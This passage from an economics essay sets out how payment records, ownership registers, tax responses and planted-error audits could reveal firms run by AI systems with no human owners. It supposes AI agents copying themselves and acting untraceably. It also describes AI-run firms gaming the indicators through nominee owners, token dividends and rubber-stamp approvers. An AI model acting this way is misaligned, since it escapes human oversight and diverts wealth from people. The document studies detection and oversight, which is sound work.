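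Other measures might show more directly whether researchers still choose what to work on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking capital's share of research spending and how researchers spend their time. Capital's share would rise whenever a company bought more processors, even if people chose every experiment. Researchers' time is a more promising measure. If they went from spending ten hours a week choosing experiments to one, while the number of experiments grew, AI systems would probably be making more of the choices.

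### Tying each AI agent to a person

To apply such measures across the economy, researchers would need records of which AI agent did what, and on whose behalf. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a case from 2030 that shows how hard this could be. A man lets an AI agent speed up his internet connection, and it makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which agent made the decision.

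One account distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity ties every action by an AI system to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another, so that the law can reward or punish the right one.

To provide both, Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but the law would require identifiable human owners, which would rule out the ownerless pairs of companies in the previous section. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. A contract, loan application or sale of assets would have no legal effect without the certificate. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough companies to adopt the form voluntarily, so they also consider legal mandates.

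An A-corp would have the same combination of human owners and AI decision-makers as the electricity company at the start of this section. Its certificates would show who is responsible for a payment, but the owner's name would be attached to every payment, including those she knew nothing about. For our purposes, the records would also need to show whether a person approved the payment first, and how long she took. A month's records for one A-corp might then look like this:

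| Payment | Amount | Who chose it | Human approval before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | $8 million | AI manager | Yes, after 40 seconds |
| Cloud computing | $6 million | Another AI agent, with the manager's permission | No |
| Fuel contract | $5 million | AI manager | No |
| Office building | $1 million | The owner | Yes, after two weeks |

From these records, a researcher could calculate that AI systems chose 95% of the spending and that 55% had no human approval. The turbine order is harder to classify, because the owner may have studied it for a week before it reached her screen, or she may have approved it without reading it. An auditor could find out by sending her a similar order with an obvious flaw. If she approved that in 40 seconds too, the office building, which accounts for 5% of the spending, would be the only payment she had clearly directed.

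## Which indicators together would tell the explanations apart?

Payment records like these would show who directs a firm's money, but not who owns the firm. The other tests have limits too. A self-expanding firm can have a healthy q, most human-run firms ignore a dividend tax cut, and one British company in five names no person as its owner. A researcher would have to combine several tests, so it helps to set out what each explanation predicts on each one.

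In the table, + means high or yes, − means negative or no, 0 means about zero or no reaction, ± means the indicator could be + or −, and ? means researchers usually can't observe it. The last row assumes that AI systems run the firm, since that is the case people fear.

| | Gross saving | Net lending | Outside finance | q | **Payout response to taxes** | **Identified ultimate owner** | Human approval of investment | Purchases from other AI-run firms |
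|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment boom | + | − | + | + | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Tax-driven retention | + | + | 0 | ± | + | + | + | 0 |
| Private or offshore ownership | ± | ± | ± | ? | ± | ? | + | 0 |
| Human-owned AI-run firms | ± | ± | ± | ± | + | + | − | ± |
| Ownerless self-expanding firms | + | 0 | ± | ? | 0 | − | − | + |

The two bold columns separate the last two rows. Ownership does this much better than the payout response, because a human-owned AI-run firm might also ignore a tax change if, for example, pension funds held all its shares. Outside finance can occasionally separate them too, because a firm isn't ownerless if people have just bought new shares in it.

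Human approval is the only column that separates both of the last two rows from the three ordinary explanations, but it has the same sign in both. A researcher who could fill in only two columns should therefore choose human approval and the owner, and national accounts contain neither. Gross saving is + or ± in every row. Net lending separates the explanations slightly better, although Amazon's was close to zero in 2025, when people were in charge throughout.

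Some of these entries will become outdated. The last column has zeros because there are hardly any AI-run firms to buy from. If such firms became common, an ordinary bakery would buy from them too. The rows also overlap, since a family could own an AI-run firm that retains its profits for tax reasons during a boom.

### How much one indicator is worth

If 10 of 1,000 firms belong in the last row, the prior is 1%. That is far higher than any realistic figure today, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The table compares a rise in saving with a much better test, and all its probabilities are assumptions.

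| | Rise in saving | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result for a feared firm | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a positive result for any other firm | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Feared firms with a positive result | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Other firms with a positive result | 594 of 990 | about 20 of 990 |
| **Chance that a firm with a positive result is a feared one** | **1.5%** | **29%** |

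The last row applies Bayes' rule. For rising saving, the result is 9 ÷ (9 + 594), or about 1.5%. This indicator detects more of the AI-controlled firms than the better test does, but it barely raises the estimate from 1% because saving is also rising at so many other firms.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few feared firms. If the better test falsely flagged 1% of other firms instead of 2%, the share of flagged firms that are feared firms would rise from 29% to 45%. If it caught all ten feared firms but still falsely flagged 2% of the others, that share would rise only to 34%.

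Researchers can already measure a test's false-alarm rate by running it on firms they know people own and run, but they can't measure how often it would detect an AI-controlled firm, because they have no confirmed example to try it on. With a prior probability of one in a million that a firm is AI-controlled, a positive result on even the better test would raise that probability to only about 1 in 25,000.

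### Why the results don't simply multiply

Suppose a firm has positive results on two tests, each as good as the better one above. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1,600, which would raise the probability from 1% to 94%.

This is correct only if the tests give false alarms for unrelated reasons. Suppose the first test looks for an owner and the second checks whether dividends respond to a tax change. A rich family that holds its company through an offshore shell is likely to cause false alarms on both, because the register shows no person and the shell doesn't pay the dividend tax. If half of the 20 ordinary firms that fail the first test also fail the second, about 10 remain, alongside 6.4 AI-controlled firms on average. The probability is then 6.4 ÷ 16.3, or 39%, so the second test adds 10 percentage points to the probability instead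 of 65.

The accounting indicators overlap even more, since any two of gross saving, investment and net lending determine the third. High saving, high investment and zero net lending therefore count as only two pieces of evidence.

A test of human approval should add more to an ownership search than a second financial test would, because an offshore shell has no obvious effect on whether directors read investment proposals. Researchers could check this by recording how often ordinary firms get positive results on both the ownership search and the approval test.

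### The records a researcher would need

Four kinds of records would fill in most of the table. None of them exists in one place.

| Records | Who holds them | What blocks linkage | Closest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts linked to tax returns | Company registers and tax authorities | Tax secrecy | Norway |
| Ownership chains | Company registers, tax authorities and banks | Privacy law, and secrecy in offshore centers | Norway, for chains that stay inside the country |
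| Payments between firms | Tax authorities and banks | Tax and bank secrecy | Belgium |
| From-whom-to-whom accounts | Central banks | Published tables show sectors, and the records behind them are confidential | Euro area |

Norway comes closest to having the data for the first two rows because researchers there have already matched company profits to named shareholders. In the United States, Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns confidential. The tax authority can give the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) some corporate data for statistical work, but outside researchers can't get a company's return just by asking. The United States also lacks the shareholder register needed for the second row.

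Belgian firms registered for value added tax must report each year how much they sold to each registered customer, if the total exceeds €250. The national bank can therefore map payments between almost all Belgian businesses. The records show how much one firm paid another, but not what it bought. They also leave out foreign suppliers, which is a serious gap if a firm rents its AI systems from abroad.

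From-whom-to-whom accounts cover financial claims. Ordinary financial accounts give each sector's total assets and total debts, while these accounts, as Willeke and Matas-Mir explain, break down each asset and liability by both creditor and debtor sector. Suppose a country's companies have issued shares worth 1,000:

| Who holds the shares | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Households, pension funds and insurers | 700 | 500 |
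| Other nonfinancial companies | 100 | 300 |
| Foreigners | 200 | 200 |

The total that companies have issued is 1,000 in both years, but the breakdown shows that companies own a growing part of each other. We would expect this if ownerless firms were buying up shares, but ordinary holding companies would have the same effect. A researcher can therefore use these accounts to judge whether a problem could be large, but not to identify the firms involved.

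The Central Bank of Ireland links to a tool that shows such connections for every euro area country. The European Central Bank's *Euro area economic and financial developments by institutional sector* (2024) added a breakdown, by borrowing sector, of loans from "other financial institutions", a group that excludes ordinary banks. This group supplied 23% of the financial sector's loans to nonfinancial companies, so many unusual lenders would appear in it.

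But the chain of ownership often leads abroad. Sánchez Serrano's *Sectoral interconnectedness in the euro area economies* finds that in Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta, investment funds and other financial institutions are at the center of the network, with few links to domestic sectors and strong ones to the rest of the world. A claim that passes through Luxembourg may then appear in the data as a claim by "foreigners", which is no more informative than a shell company with no published shareholders. BEA says that its figures on American investment abroad currently identify only the first country the money reaches, and that it is experimenting with ways to find the last one.

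### What governments measure about AI now

The table's last column requires data on what firms buy and from whom, which official statistics are far from providing. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports that the US national accounts have no line for AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics captures AI use only implicitly, as part of software, according to *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026). The 2025 System of National Accounts makes AI a distinct type of software, but *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that statistical agencies don't collect data on which AI services firms buy.

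Agencies mostly ask whether a firm uses AI at all. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. A bakery that asked a chatbot for a slogan and a shipping company that let AI systems buy its fleet would both answer yes. Some earlier surveys distinguished heavy from light use, but Highfill and Samuels couldn't use those answers because the options kept changing. In the survey covering 2022, nearly a quarter of companies didn't know whether they used AI in production, up from 7% in the one covering 2018.

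Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* uses payment records to estimate that 46.6% of businesses use AI. Ramp sells payment cards and spending software to businesses, so its customers may not be typical, and it has an interest in promoting its data. Payment records are still closer to what a researcher needs, because they include the amount and recipient of each payment.

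The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* proposes that the survey start asking firms how much they spent on generative AI, and how much of that spending supported their own operations rather than products for customers. The U.S. Census Bureau has requested permission to drop questions from the same survey, including those on finance leases, software and research spending. Losing the question on finance leases would make the leasing problem described earlier harder to solve.

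Other official work concerns the size of the AI industry. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts American investment in AI research and development at about €90 billion. BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised in June to publish experimental statistics on how much AI production contributes to the economy through activities such as data center construction, algorithm development and energy use. BEA still listed them as planned for 2026 after September 29. An executive order that day replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, so anyone searching for the figures may need the new term.

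Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, already have an estimate. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles.) They imagine that all American data centers and AI labs sit on an island that trades with the human economy. The island produces AI services and trained models, and imports electricity and human labor. In billions of dollars for 2025:

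AI services 164.4 + training 109.6 − electricity 11.9 − labor 11.3 = about 251

The island is useful here because a self-expanding economy would keep a growing share of its output. On these figures, training, which stays there, makes up 40% of the island's output. But the 40% follows from two assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey have almost no data on how computing power divides between training and serving customers, so they assume an equal split, and they value services at 1.5 times the computing cost. Training's share is therefore 1 ÷ 2.5 in every year, whatever the actual split. If AI companies reported that split, the share could indicate how far the AI industry produces for its own growth.

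Usage data could come from AI providers, which already meter how much text their models process. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes turning those records into an index by industry and region. The providers would combine and anonymize the data before sharing them. This would protect their customers but remove the link to individual firms needed to find those run by AI.

Even complete statistics on AI purchases would leave part of the last column empty, because they wouldn't show which sellers are run by AI. People run OpenAI, which sells AI, while an AI-run farm might sell only wheat. Coyle and Poquiz similarly argue that if statisticians had recorded what industries bought from each other when steam engines were spreading, their tables would have shown more engines and cotton, but not the rise of the factory.

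### One firm, step by step

Suppose a country has linked all four kinds of records. One of its data-center operators has gross saving of 200 a year, invests all of it, and hasn't paid a dividend in eight years. A researcher would start with the cheapest records and leave the expensive inspection for last.

When the industry's building boom ended three years ago, competitors cut their investment and resumed paying dividends, but this company's accounts show that it kept building. Its newest data centers earn 3% a year, while investors in similar projects require 8%, so each 100 it spends creates an asset worth about 38. An investment boom no longer explains why the company retains its earnings. If the new data centers had earned 16%, the researcher couldn't have ruled out a boom.

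Last year the government suspended its dividend tax for twelve months. The firm had plenty of cash from earlier years and its tax return shows no benefit from keeping it, yet it paid nothing out. An owner waiting for a lower tax rate would almost certainly have taken the money, which rules out tax-driven retention. The firm could still have an offshore owner who never paid the tax.

The firm's shares belong to a foreign holding company, which belongs to two companies that own each other. The authorities there provide complete and current shareholder lists, and nobody has an option or contract that gives them a right to the profits. This rules out private and offshore ownership, as well as a human-owned firm run by AI. If the authorities had refused to cooperate, the researcher could not have ruled out either explanation and could only have recorded "owner not found".

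**Payments.** Someone might still be taking money out through inflated consulting fees or loans the firm doesn't expect to be repaid. The researcher finds no payments to people beyond ordinary wages, which makes a hidden owner unlikely. Most of the firm's spending goes to four suppliers, which buy computing from the firm. She would have to examine each supplier the same way to tell whether it is AI-run.

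**From-whom-to-whom accounts** don't rule out any of the explanations, because they don't identify individual firms. They show that companies hold only a small and stable part of each other's shares, so there probably aren't many large firms like this one, whatever it is.

After checking all four kinds of records, the researcher still doesn't know who runs the firm. The two insurance brokers from the first section have human directors, and they could have reached this stage too if they had expanded instead of paying bonuses. So an auditor runs the planted-error test from the previous section at the firm. If the directors catch the flawed projects, people are enlarging a company that nobody owns. If the directors approve every flawed project within a minute, and nobody else at the firm could have stopped the projects, the firm belongs in the last row of the table.

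### Cost, privacy and firms that know the test

Collecting these indicators would be expensive, and businesses already complain about filling in surveys. But companies file accounts and tax returns anyway, so the extra cost would come mainly from linking those records and carrying out audits. Most firms would never be audited. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the largest companies account for much of total investment. If a country checked its 1,000 largest companies and desk research left 50 to audit at $200,000 each, the audits would cost $10 million. This would miss small AI-run firms, but they would have little effect on the economy yet.

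The privacy objection is harder to answer. A database that links every company to its owners, taxes and payments would be valuable to thieves and to governments that wanted to punish their opponents. Statistical offices reduce this risk by replacing names with codes, keeping the data on secure computers and publishing only totals. With these protections, they can still produce good estimates of how many ownerless firms exist. A regulator that wanted to act against one would need its own legal powers and its own investigation, because confidentiality laws generally forbid statisticians to pass on what they learn about a particular company. Codes also give little protection to very large companies. If a country has only one data-center operator of a certain size, anyone who sees its figures can identify it.

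The indicators might also stop working once firms knew about them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. An AI-run firm could pay a token dividend after each tax change, register a paid nominee as its owner, and employ someone to approve its decisions as a formality.

Some of these indicators are harder to fake than others, though, and a good set would favor those. A firm can easily appoint a nominee or pay one small dividend. Passing a surprise audit is harder, because the firm would need people who understood its projects and could stop them, and then it would no longer be AI-run. Large payments to people over ten years are also harder to fake, because a firm that made them, even to avoid suspicion, would no longer be keeping its profits from people.

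### Why not just watch households?

Someone worried that people will lose out could measure what households receive and spend instead of studying firms. This would capture any loss of household income, even from causes nobody anticipated, and the data already exist. BEA publishes figures on how personal income is divided among American households, and in 2025 it added an experimental, more timely estimate for each fifth of the population. Unlike distributional accounts, however, these figures leave out most retained profits.

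Household figures are probably the better warning sign, but they don't show the cause. If consumption fell from 70% to 60% of GDP, shareholders might be financing a boom that will repay them later, or ownerless firms might be keeping the money permanently. A government that confused the two could end a useful boom by taxing it, or fail to act because it expected dividends that the firms would never pay.

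Household consumption figures can also look healthy while households lose ownership of companies. Suppose an ownerless firm spends 100 a year buying shares from pensioners, who spend the money on travel. Household consumption rises by 100 a year, while people's claim on future profits shrinks. The from-whom-to-whom accounts would record the shares moving from households to companies each year, but household consumption wouldn't fall until the pensioners ran out of shares to sell.
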